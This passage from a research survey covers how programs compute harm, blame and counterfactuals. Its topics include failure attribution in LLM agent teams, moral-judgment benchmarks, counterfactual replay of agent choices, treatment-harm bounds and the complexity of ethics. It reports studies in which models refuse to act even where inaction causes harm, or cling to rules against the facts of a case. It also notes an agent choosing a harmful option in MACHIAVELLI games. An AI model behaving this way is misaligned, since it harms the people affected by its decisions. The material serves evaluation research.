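Developers face a similar problem when a team of language models fails at a task. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the team's run as a structural causal model. The program has a model repeat one step, lets the run continue from there, and measures how the chance of failure changes. A Shapley calculation assigns blame to steps that matter only in combination. The method's tests used artificial failures with known causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also argues for running the alternative instead of only reasoning about it.

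Other methods have a language model read the record of the run. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs the model not to blame an agent that only followed a faulty agent's orders, unless its own action also contributed to the failure. When a team gets stuck repeating a failed step, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) holds the planner responsible if it keeps to the same approach despite signs of failure. If the planner tries sensible new approaches and the agent carrying them out still fails, that agent is responsible.

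These methods help developers find what to repair. They are closer to Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility than to blame, because developers use them to locate the faulty step, not to judge what the agent could have foreseen or what it would have had to give up to avoid the failure.

### Should the agent have known better?

A program can rarely get the probabilities and costs that these definitions of blame require. If the risk of the doctor's drug is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the degree of blameworthiness could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.18. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents lack complete probabilities and utilities, and that people would disagree about what a reasonable person's should be. They suggest working with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Blackstone rule is one way to do this, but it would clear the doctor completely if the range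 extended down to 0.1, the risk of the operation.

A harder problem is that judging people by their own beliefs can excuse laziness. Suppose the doctor thought the drug was safe because he never read the warning that came with it. By his own beliefs, δ is zero, so he has no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the program can use the probability he would have assigned if he had read the warning, which brings his degree of blame back to 0.12. They apply the same reasoning to a driver who has drunk several beers and thinks an accident is unlikely.

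The formula works with either set of beliefs, but it does not determine which to use. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used what the agent believed, what it should have believed, and what it believed afterwards. According to *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025), the choice depends on the kind of fault. Blame for intentional wrongdoing requires actual knowledge, while blame for negligence requires only reasonably foreseeable consequences.

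To judge negligence, a program therefore needs a norm of care that specifies how much an agent should find out and what precautions it should take. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes one proposal, under which behaviour is negligent if the probability of a loss times its size exceeds the expected benefit. This test is disputed, and it requires the same kind of numbers as the formula for blame. AI developers could also argue that the benefits of their systems outweigh even large risks.

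A program could also take its norm of care from custom. American courts often rely on custom, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not having a working radio receiver aboard, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A program that had learned its norm from other tugboats would not have required a receiver.

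## Can language models reason about what would have happened?

The formulas for harm and blame start from a causal model that somebody has written down, but a language model can start from a story in ordinary words and give a verdict in seconds. One question is whether it judges the counterfactuals in the story correctly, for example whether a patient would have died anyway. A separate question is what an agent run by a language model would have done if its own situation had been different.

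### Early tests on moral stories

Psychologists have long changed one detail of a story at a time to see which details affect people's judgments. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 206 such stories, 144 about what caused an event and 62 about whether an action was permissible. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no. A model counted as agreeing with them if it leaned the same way, or if it was undecided where they were split. The best model, GPT-4, agreed on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. People were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed with them on 47% of the moral stories.

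People are more likely to accept a harm if it would have happened anyway, and GPT-4, ChatGPT and the first Claude showed the same tendency. People are also more likely to accept harm as a side effect than as a means to an end, but Nie and colleagues found no model that clearly showed this tendency.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, controlled the stories more tightly. They drew a causal graph for each dilemma and had GPT-4 fill in the details. In one, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which deprives residents of it for a while. Eight versions vary whether the loss is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor acts or fails to stop a colleague. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all found the harm less permissible when it was a means and when it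 was avoidable. For people, avoidability had more than twice as large an effect as whether the harm was a means. Whether the harm came from acting or failing to act made no clear difference.

The causal structure is explicit in these stories, though. They include phrases such as "as a means to" and the information that a city mandate would have closed the park anyway, so a model can respond to the wording without working out a counterfactual. When GPT-4 wrote the stories, it could not reliably distinguish means from side effects, and the researchers had to supervise that stage.

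Deciding when to break a rule takes a different kind of "what if" reasoning. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents 148 variations on three rules: no jumping the queue, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into a summer camp's pool. 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of a deli queue, but only 5% would let someone skip an airport queue when their flight leaves in three hours.

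OpenAI's InstructGPT matched the majority in 64% of cases, barely better than the 61% for always answering "no". Nearly all its mistakes came from sticking to the rule. Jin and colleagues then had it answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose if someone broke it, before giving a verdict. Accuracy rose only to 66%, but the share of mistakes that were too strict fell to about two-thirds. The model was worst at judging whether an action fitted the rule's purpose, where it did little better than chance.

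Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, asked for counterfactuals directly. Their prompts take a model through five steps:

1. Pose counterfactual questions about the scenario.
2. Answer them and point out moral conflicts.
3. Summarise whether the person did something wrong.
4. Choose the best of several summaries.
5. Answer the original question.

On a standard test of everyday moral judgments, Google's Flan-PaLM scored 57% when it answered at once, 53% when prompted to reason step by step, and 66% with the five steps. But when the prompt included five worked examples and the researchers took a majority vote over several answers, ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 79% and the counterfactual version 80%. Many of the questions the model generated were not strictly counterfactual. For a story about cutting children's hair, it generated questions about why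 the person had done it and whether the children were happy with the result. Some of the gain may therefore have come from filling in missing facts.

### What moves newer models?

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which somebody could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed one thing at a time by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning the strangers into the agent's family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

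The same changes moved 132 people in the same direction as the models. Family ties moved people most (12 points), followed by suffering (11) and benefits (8), while benefits moved the models most on average and family ties least. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether a model would shift as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer as people on half of the original dilemmas, but its shifts when family was involved barely correlated with theirs (0.09). The comparison with people covered only 20 dilemmas, so the figures for individual models are rough.

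Other work suggests that much of models' moral judgment stays fairly stable despite these shifts. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) finds that models agree with people's quick verdicts on 62% to 88% of dilemmas, and that the dilemma determines most decisions, whether or not the prompt describes the consequences. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, models favoured reporting a crime more when it was serious and less when the culprit was close to the witness, as people did in earlier studies.

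Many models give too much weight to the difference between acting and not acting. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly injured deer that a friend could put down. In one version the friend waits for your instruction, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless you intervene. Anyone who thinks the deer should die ought to answer "yes" to giving the instruction and "no" to stopping the friend. A model that answers "no" both times chooses inaction whether or not the deer dies as a result.

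Over 218 such pairs, Gemma 3 12B did this 55% of the time, GPT-4o mini 45% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 6%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash made the opposite mistake, choosing to act in both versions, 23% of the time. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas that would bring out the bias, and on a random sample the average rate fell from about 30% to 17%. They tested small or older models, so leading models may do better. They also cite a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues in which models showed a stronger bias towards inaction than people did.

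Models also respond to what a person could have known, which matters for blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has damaged their own health, for example by drinking. On a five-point scale, people rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42, and models rated it at 4.43. When the patient had no access to information about the risk, the models lowered their ratings more than people did. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random and called it unfair to decide by past behaviour. Since people and models agree about the behaviour, they seem to disagree about what should follow from it, and a hospital might well prefer the models' answer.

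| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The harm would have happened anyway | More permissible | Same in the stronger models (Nie and colleagues; Fränken and colleagues) |
| The harm is a means, not a side effect | Less permissible | No clear effect (Nie and colleagues); less permissible when the story says so (Fränken and colleagues) |
| The action uses personal force | Less permissible | Same only in ChatGPT and GPT-4 (Nie and colleagues) |
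| The victims are family | Largest shift | Smallest shift on average (Sauter and Schirmer) |
| The benefit is spelled out | Smallest shift | Largest shift on average (Sauter and Schirmer) |
| The person could not have known the risk | Less responsible | Less responsible, by a wider margin (Hosseini and colleagues) |

Trolley cases are a weak test because models are trained on so much writing about them. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of the eight models would throw the lever and one declined to choose, and their answers to the footbridge case reflected the usual concerns about force and intention. Small changes of wording in less familiar stories can expose gaps. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people think it much worse to campaign to free rightly convicted prisoners than wrongly convicted ones, while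 four models, the newest from 2024, mostly rated the two campaigns as equally moral.

Prompt changes that should not matter can also alter a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' choices could depend on whether the prompt called the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that an apparent difference between OpenAI's reasoning models and its other models on the trolley case disappeared once the prompts were corrected, and all four models would then sacrifice one person to save more.

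### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning, because a model can reach a sensible verdict for bad reasons and many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas and weighted them from -3 (critically harmful to include) to +3 (critically important). Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

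*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that on 100 of these dilemmas, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68 and 72 out of 100. It argues that these scores understate the models' ability. When the models wrote their own lists of criteria, as the experts had done, their lists covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' lists contained. It also finds that 44% of the experts' lists broke the test's requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

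But the list-writing task barely separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the experts' points, yet its answers to the dilemmas scored only 54. Identifying which considerations matter seems to be easier than answering the dilemmas well. Nearly two-fifths of the criteria in *MoReBench* give credit for identifying a consideration, and an answer can meet those criteria while being wrong about what would have happened.

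### Finding the hidden fact

Few moral stories have a counterfactual that anyone can check, but computer programs do. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, gave models short programs that use a number the model cannot see. One of their examples works like this, with r as the hidden number:

```
r is a whole number from 2 to 8

if x is above 15 and r is below 5:    output x + r
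if x is above 15 and r is 5 or more:  output r × x
if x is 15 or less:                   output r - x
```

Suppose x was 20 and the output was 23. What would the output have been if x had been 10? The model first has to infer that r was 3 (abduction), since an r of 5 or more would have produced at least 100. It then sets x to 10 (intervention) and gets 3 - 10 = -7 (prediction). These are the same steps used to answer the nurse's question about the resident's pain.

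In an easier version, the question includes the fact that r was 3, so no abduction is necessary. Accuracy was 25% to 40% lower on the full version than on the easier one, even for strong 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Vashishtha and colleagues traced the failures to the abduction step. They add that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning omitted this step and so overstated models' ability.

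Language models can be taught to reason about what would have happened. Training small models to imitate a stronger model's solutions helped them with programs similar to those in their training, but not with new kinds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers also helped them with new kinds of programs and with word problems, such as one about an office party with an undisclosed service fee.

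Most what-if questions outside a program have no single answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six leading models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 turned each answer into a graph of causes and effects, checked whether the text supported each link, and scored the answer against criteria written for that question. GPT-5.5 did best with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59. Common faults were missing steps and reverting to real-world facts. All six models gave better-supported links on scientific and technical questions than on historical and social ones, which are closer to most moral cases. The scores do not measure whether a prediction is true, and they are hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

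### Leaving the calculation to a program

One remedy is to have the language model write the causal model and an ordinary program, the solver, evaluate it. In the example above, the solver would try every r from 2 to 8, keep the one that gives 23, and run the causal model again with x = 10. It would never skip the abduction step. ABDA-NL and LLM+AL, mentioned earlier, divide the work similarly for rules and actions.

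For Noor's park, the language model might write:

```
park closed          if Noor renovates
facilities improve   if park closed
```

The solver then sets the park to stay open while Noor still renovates. The facilities do not improve, so closing the park was a means. If the second line read "facilities improve if Noor renovates", they would improve anyway, and the closure would be a side effect. The solver handles both cases correctly, but the moral verdict depends on a single condition that the language model wrote. GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects distinct when it wrote the stories. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the solver cannot detect those that remain, because both versions are consistent.

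Readers can inspect a written model and also know which counterfactual the verdict rests on, because the solver uses nothing else. When a language model reasons in prose, its verdict may rest on something other than the counterfactual it describes.

### Does the written reasoning affect the verdict?

A model that writes "she would have died anyway, so the doctor did no harm" may have based its verdict on the first clause, or it may have reached the verdict for other reasons and added that clause as a justification.

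Some evidence suggests that what a model writes does affect its answer. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the model's answers to its own questions became part of the next prompt, and accuracy rose by nine points. Vashishtha and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, but the models began to write out the three steps and got more answers right.

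Some evidence points the other way. When Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT to explain its verdicts, every explanation supported the verdict, but 79% quoted the rule and ignored the new facts of the case. The labels "(A)" and "(B)" can also change a verdict, though no explanation would cite them as a moral reason. Sauter and Schirmer found that letting models reason before answering changed their results only marginally. In the kidney cases, most models assigned the patient more responsibility when they reasoned first but were no more likely to act on it.

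Outsiders also have trouble studying the reasoning because companies tend to release only summaries of what their models write before answering, as *MoReBench* notes. With access to the full text, a researcher could change "she would have died anyway" to "she would have lived" in that text and see whether the verdict changed. The researcher would need to keep the randomness the same in both runs, because language models choose their words partly at random and the verdict might change even without the edit.

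### Replaying an agent's choice

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every possible token, and a common way to choose one is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Once the random numbers are set, the input determines the text. These numbers are the background conditions of a structural causal model, so a program can hold them fixed, change the input, and compute what the language model would have written.

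Suppose a language model runs the nursing home robot and must write either "wake" or "wait". The numbers here are invented.

| | Score | Random number | Total | Score if a nurse had reported pain | Total with the same random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wake" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| "wait" | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The robot waited, but with the nurse's report it would have woken the resident. If nobody recorded the random numbers, a program has to infer them from the robot's choice, which shows only that the numbers favoured "wait" by more than 0.5. With the nurse's report, the robot would still have waited 48% of the time across all the random numbers consistent with that choice, compared with 18% of the time on a fresh run. Observing a token always makes that token more likely in the counterfactual than on a fresh run.

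That is reasonable as long as the token means the same thing in both situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which it does not. An agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The word-by-word method makes option 2 more likely, so it predicts boldness from an agent that has just been cautious. In longer texts, the random numbers favour particular words at particular positions, even if the surrounding sentence has changed meaning.

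### Abstract counterfactuals

Pona and colleagues carry over the meaning of the action and not its wording. They add a variable Y for whatever feature matters, here whether the action is cautious or courageous. The method then follows three steps:

1. **Infer** the background conditions that explain the observed meaning. Hiding from the bear was cautious, so conditions that favour caution become more likely.
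2. **Carry these conditions over** to the new situation, and work out how likely each meaning is there.
3. **Translate back into actions.** Within each meaning, the program divides the probability among the actions in proportion to how likely the agent is to choose them in the new situation.

Suppose that in the jungle the agent would normally choose option 1 with probability 0.3, option 2 (facing the lion) with 0.5 and option 3 with 0.2, and that only option 2 is courageous. If the second step gives caution a probability of 0.9, options 1 and 3 split it in their original ratio of 3 to 2 and get 0.54 and 0.36, while option 2 falls to 0.1. The method doesn't need access to the model's internal scores, but it usually needs many samples from the model.

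The first test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures annotated for whether each choice involves physical harm, dishonesty, power-seeking and so on. In one scene the agent, a small language model called OLMo-1B, chose option 0, which caused physical harm. For a different scene, the abstract method raised the probability of the harmful options, while the word-by-word method raised the probability of option 0, regardless of what that option now meant. The new scene also had an extra option, for which the original choice provided no random number.

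Pona and colleagues present only selected scenes from these games and give no overall score. The annotations follow automatically from the choice, so the meaning has no randomness of its own. Taken literally, the paper's equations would therefore carry nothing over to the new scene. The reported shift makes sense only if the program treats the agent as drawing a meaning at random and holds that draw fixed.

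Two larger experiments used ordinary text. In one, the researchers altered GPT-2 XL internally so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. In the other, they changed the last word of a prompt taken from Reddit and checked whether the continuation expressed the same emotion. The table shows how often the feature changed when it was meant to stay the same. People defined some of the categories, and another language model found the others.

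| Feature and model | Categories from | Word by word (%) | Abstract (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | People | 40 | 4 |
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | Language model | 38 | 12 |
| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | People | 32 | 2 |
| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | Language model | 54 | 27 |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 1B | People | 37 | 5 |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 1B | Language model | 67 | 41 |

The abstract method did much better, but it works by favouring text with the original meaning, so its low rate of change is partly a result of its design. The experiments cannot show that the model would have written these texts. Someone also has to choose the feature that Y records. If Y recorded honesty instead of courage, hiding from the bear would be little help in working out what would have happened with the lion.

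The two methods answer different questions. If the agent's operator recorded the random numbers, replaying them gives exactly what that program would have written, even if the agent would have faced the lion. The abstract method estimates what an agent that had just shown caution would have done. An engineer tracing a fault needs the replay, while someone judging whether the agent is generally careful would learn more from the abstract method.

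## When can the causal model not be known, or the answer not be computed?

An engineer who has recorded a language model's random numbers can replay its choice under different conditions, but a doctor cannot do the same with a patient, even with more computing power. For other moral questions, a program has all the facts it needs, but working out the answer would take longer than anyone can wait.

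### Bounds on harm

The treatment described earlier kills 20% of patients, and half of untreated patients recover from the disease. The causal model implied that 10 in every 100 patients die from the treatment when they would have recovered without it. No trial can confirm that figure, because a trial compares two separate groups and shows only that 80 in 100 patients recover with treatment and 50 in 100 without.

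Let h be the number of people the treatment harms. They are among the 50 who would recover untreated, so 50 − h recover either way. Since 80 recover when treated, 80 − (50 − h) = 30 + h recover only if treated. That leaves 20 − h who die either way. None of these numbers can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 20. A larger trial would measure the 80 and the 50 more precisely, but it would not narrow this range.

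| Of every 100 patients | h = 0 | h = 10 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Recover only if treated | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Harm-penalized utility of treating | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last row uses a harm aversion of 2, which means that treatment must save more than three people for each one it harms. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5. A program should therefore treat patients if h is 0 or 10 but not if it is 20, although all three models fit the trial perfectly. The decision changes at h = 15. If the harm aversion were below 1.5, treatment would score higher for every possible h, and the program would not need to know the true value.

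Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that a trial alone can determine how many patients a treatment harms only when one group's outcome is certain, for example if no treated patient dies. They call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

### What a survey can add

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) narrow the range by adding observational data about patients who choose for themselves. In their simplest example, 10% of patients in a trial die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. Suppose that outside the trial, everyone who chooses the drug survives, and so does everyone who declines it. Some of these patients must have avoided death by choosing correctly, so the drug must have an effect.

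The same reasoning works for the treatment in the table. Suppose a survey finds that half of patients outside the trial take it, and that 34 of every 50 takers and 44 of every 50 refusers recover. If the survey and the trial cover the same kind of people, a program can combine them:

- In the trial, 50 in 100 recovered untreated. Refusers account for 44 of these, so only 6 of the 50 takers would have recovered without treatment.
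- In the trial, 80 in 100 recovered when treated. Takers account for 34 of these, so 46 of the 50 refusers would have recovered with treatment, and 4 would have died.

The treatment can harm at most those 6 takers and 4 refusers, so h is at most 10 and the program can recommend treatment.

A different survey could prove that the treatment does harm. If all 50 takers and all 50 refusers recovered, the takers would make up 50 of the 80 people who recover when treated. Only 30 of the refusers would then recover with treatment, although all 50 recover without it, so h would be exactly 20.

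An assumption can also replace missing data. If the treatment never harms anyone, h is 0 and the treatment saves exactly 30 in 100. In Mueller and Pearl's partial test of this assumption, the survey's overall recovery rate must lie between the trial's two rates. The first survey passes, with 78 recoveries in 100, and the second fails, with 100 in 100. Passing does not prove the assumption, since the first survey is also consistent with 10 people being harmed.

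### Seeing, doing and imagining

These bounds illustrate a general result about three levels of causal question, which Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example of each. "What does a symptom tell us about the disease?" is about seeing, and we can answer it from observations. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about doing, and answering it generally requires an experiment. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about imagining, which involves counterfactuals.

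*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) states that answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits the formal result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, to Bareinboim and colleagues. Roughly, the theorem shows that information from one level almost never determines all the answers at the next. For example, the three models in the table predict the same results for every experiment but imply different answers about who would have lived. The limit comes from the data, not the learner, so it applies equally to a statistician, a neural network and any future AI.

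Data can still determine some counterfactual probabilities. For example, the trial and the survey together established how many takers would have recovered without treatment. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a complete account of which counterfactual probabilities experiments can determine.

### Should decisions depend on such numbers?

Mueller and Pearl think treatment decisions should take into account how many patients a drug saves and how many it kills, as well as its average effect. Suppose a drug relieves pain, and 10% of patients die whether or not they take it. If the drug has no effect on anyone's survival, everybody in pain would want it. If it saves the 10% who would otherwise have died but kills a different 10%, many would refuse it. A doctor who knew only that the average effect on survival was zero could not warn them of this risk.

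In their main example, 49% of both men and women in a trial recover with a drug and 21% recover without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% recover whether they take it or refuse it. Among women, 27% of those who take it recover, compared with 70% of those who refuse. With these invented figures, the bounds shrink to single numbers. The drug saves 28% of women and harms none, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The trial alone would not have revealed this difference between the sexes.

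Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". Under a rule that required three people saved for each one harmed, men would not get the drug, because it saves 49% of them and harms 21%. Only 21% of the men would then recover, instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn would give a treatment whenever it raises the recovery rate among patients with the same known characteristics. No other rule based on the same information produces more recoveries.

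They also show why the numbers in the example are so exact. A man would certainly die if he took the drug without wanting it, or wanted it and did not take it. A doctor could therefore ask each man what he wanted and do as he said, and 70% would recover. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud use the same information to prove that the two approaches agree on whether a treatment is harmful. They compare average outcomes separately for patients who do and do not want the treatment, which also shows which group is at risk.

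That theorem covers whether the data prove that a treatment harms anyone, not how many people it may harm. In the first survey above, treatment raises the recovery rate among both takers and refusers, and the lower bound on h is zero, so neither method detects harm. A harm-averse doctor would still want to know whether h could exceed 15.

In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud object that patients never find out whether a treatment harmed them in the counterfactual sense, so nobody can check a harm-averse policy against its results. If the possible range includes both good and bad verdicts, somebody also has to choose a decision rule, such as minimising the worst possible regret or picking the option with the best worst case. Different rules can lead to different treatments.

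Combining a trial with a survey is also risky in practice. Dawid and Senn describe an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which patients on the same drug had different outcomes in the two parts. A trial and a survey usually differ much more than those parts did.

But Watson and Beckers (2026) point out in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that a program may not need the exact number, because it only has to determine which side of the threshold the number is on. They apply this to one of Dawid and Senn's own examples, in which the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 12% even with survey data. The treatment still passes the three-to-one rule, because it would fail only if it harmed at least 14%.

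Koch and colleagues show that a trial can determine any score that adds up a separate term for each treatment's outcome. A penalty for harm does not have this form, because it depends on whether the same patient would both die with the treatment and recover without it.

### Assumptions that change the verdict

Dawid and Senn also object that talk of what "would have happened" to a patient makes sense only if each patient's outcome is fixed in advance. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise in which causes may leave the outcome partly to chance. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovering if untreated and an 80% chance if treated, and the two outcomes are independent. Then there is a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance that she would recover if untreated but die if treated, even though the treatment improves her chance of recovery.

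Watson and Beckers prove that allowing for chance does not by itself change the bounds, but it makes new assumptions possible. The table shows their results under the three-to-one rule for a trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21% and another invented survey.

| What the program relies on | Share harmed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial | 0 to 21% | Undecided |
| The trial and the survey | 0 to 16% | Undecided |
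| Both, if treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 0 to 11.5% | Treat |
| Both, if treatment never harms anyone | 0 | Treat |

The assumption in the third row is enough to answer the question, and it is much weaker than the one in the fourth. Either assumption could be wrong, and we could not tell from the data.

An experiment with a model learned from data shows how an error of this kind can go unnoticed. Watson and Beckers fitted a causal model to data on the education, income and age of 48,842 people, then hid age from the analysis. They tried to calculate how often a university degree makes the difference between a high income and a low one. Without further assumptions, the range of possible answers was 16 percentage points wide. It shrank to 3 points when they assumed that the hidden factor never brings any of the model's probabilities within about 0.12 of 0 or 1.

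That margin was correct, because the researchers had built the model and could look it up. But the data were also compatible with margins of up to about 0.16, which were wrong. Watson and Beckers warn that a wrong margin can produce a range that excludes the true answer. They suggest reporting results for several margins, so readers can see how much the results depend on the margin chosen.

A causal model drafted by a language model should be handled the same way. Suppose a language model reads a report of the trial with recovery rates of 80% and 50%, and writes "anyone who would recover untreated also recovers when treated". This sets h to 0, and a harm-averse program recommends the treatment. If it had written "everyone who dies when treated would have recovered untreated", h would be 20 and the program would advise against the treatment. Both sentences fit the report, so checking the draft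 against the data would not rule out either one. A safer program would compute its recommendation for every value of h that the data allow, and tell the doctor when the recommendations differ.

### How fast the futures multiply

Even with the right causal model, a program may not be able to finish the calculation. A robot with five possible actions at each step has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten actions. At a million sequences a second, it could check them all in about ten seconds. For 20 steps there are about 95 trillion sequences, which would take about three years.

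Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studies how quickly such problems grow. To separate the difficulty of choosing from that of predicting, he first imagines a program that can ask an infallible oracle how good the outcome of any plan would be. To choose the best single action, the program asks one question per action. If it may combine any of n actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans, and far more if the order matters. Four actions give 15 plans, or 64 if order matters. Twenty actions give about a million, or more than six billion billion if order matters.

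Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The table lists some harder classes. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP-complete | A program can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case | Finding the most probable explanation of the evidence in a network of causes |
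| PSPACE-complete | A program needs only a moderate amount of memory, but may need an enormous amount of time | Many planning problems, and acting on partial information for a limited time |
| Undecidable | No program can always give the answer | Finding the best policy on partial information over an unlimited future |

Prediction is also hard, because calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard too. But the difficulty depends heavily on the network's structure, and the calculation is quick if each event depends only on the one before it.

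Judging a finished plan can be much easier than finding the best one. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes how Lindner and colleagues write each moral principle as a formula and use a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true of a given plan. To apply a rule against lying, the program only has to check the plan for lies, but to apply utilitarianism, it must also establish that no other plan would turn out better, which requires solving the whole planning problem.

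Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This rules out a machine that always finds the exact best answer, a standard people do not meet either. The results describe how much computation the worst cases need as problems grow, and Stenseke notes that small problems may cause no trouble. A nursing home robot deciding whether to wake a resident has little to compute.

### The cost of finding a cause

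Programs that assign blame or measure harm often have to determine what caused an outcome. Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation lets a program choose which other facts to hold fixed, and 20 yes-or-no facts allow more than a million choices.

The difficulty depends on which version of the definition the program uses. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that under the original version the problem is NP-complete if every variable has only two values and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if variables can have more. Σ₂ᵖ-complete roughly means that the program has to search for a choice that works no matter what choice follows it. The problem is harder still under a later version, which made a small correction to the definition.

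Halpern's later version, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), is easier to compute. It places the problem in a class called Dᵖ, which combines two questions:

- Is there a set of facts that, when held fixed, makes the outcome depend on the suspected cause? If somebody proposes such a set, a program can check it quickly.
- Is every part of the suspected cause necessary? If somebody proposes a smaller cause that would be enough, a program can check that quickly too.

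The program may have to search for these proposals because it isn't given them. The harm definition of Beckers and colleagues also depends on what caused the outcome, so applying it may require the same search.

Causes can be easier to compute in some kinds of model. Engineers use fault trees to show how failures of separate parts combine to bring down a system. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that a program can identify causes in these trees in polynomial time under Halpern's later version. The problem remains NP-complete under the two earlier versions.

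### What approximations give up

In practice, a program can settle for an approximate answer, but each shortcut gives up a different guarantee.

**Sampling** means simulating some of the possible futures instead of all of them. It gives a good estimate of what usually happens, but can miss rare disasters. If one future in 10,000 is catastrophic, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe.

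Looking fewer steps ahead makes the number of sequences manageable, but the program ignores everything that happens after the cutoff. A robot that plans ten steps ahead would not account for damage that its action causes at step eleven.

**Simplifying the causal model** can make exact calculation quick, but the answer is then exact only for the simplified model. Stenseke mentions an algorithm that approximates probabilities in polynomial time if the model contains no extreme probabilities, such as those near zero. A medication robot could not safely leave those out, since a fatal overdose ought to be one of the least likely events in its model.

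**Accepting a plan that is good enough** can come with a guarantee, for example that the plan is at least half as good as the best one. Even with that guarantee, the program may return a plan that saves 50 people when the best plan would save 100. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable, and Stenseke notes that the answer may vary greatly from case to case.

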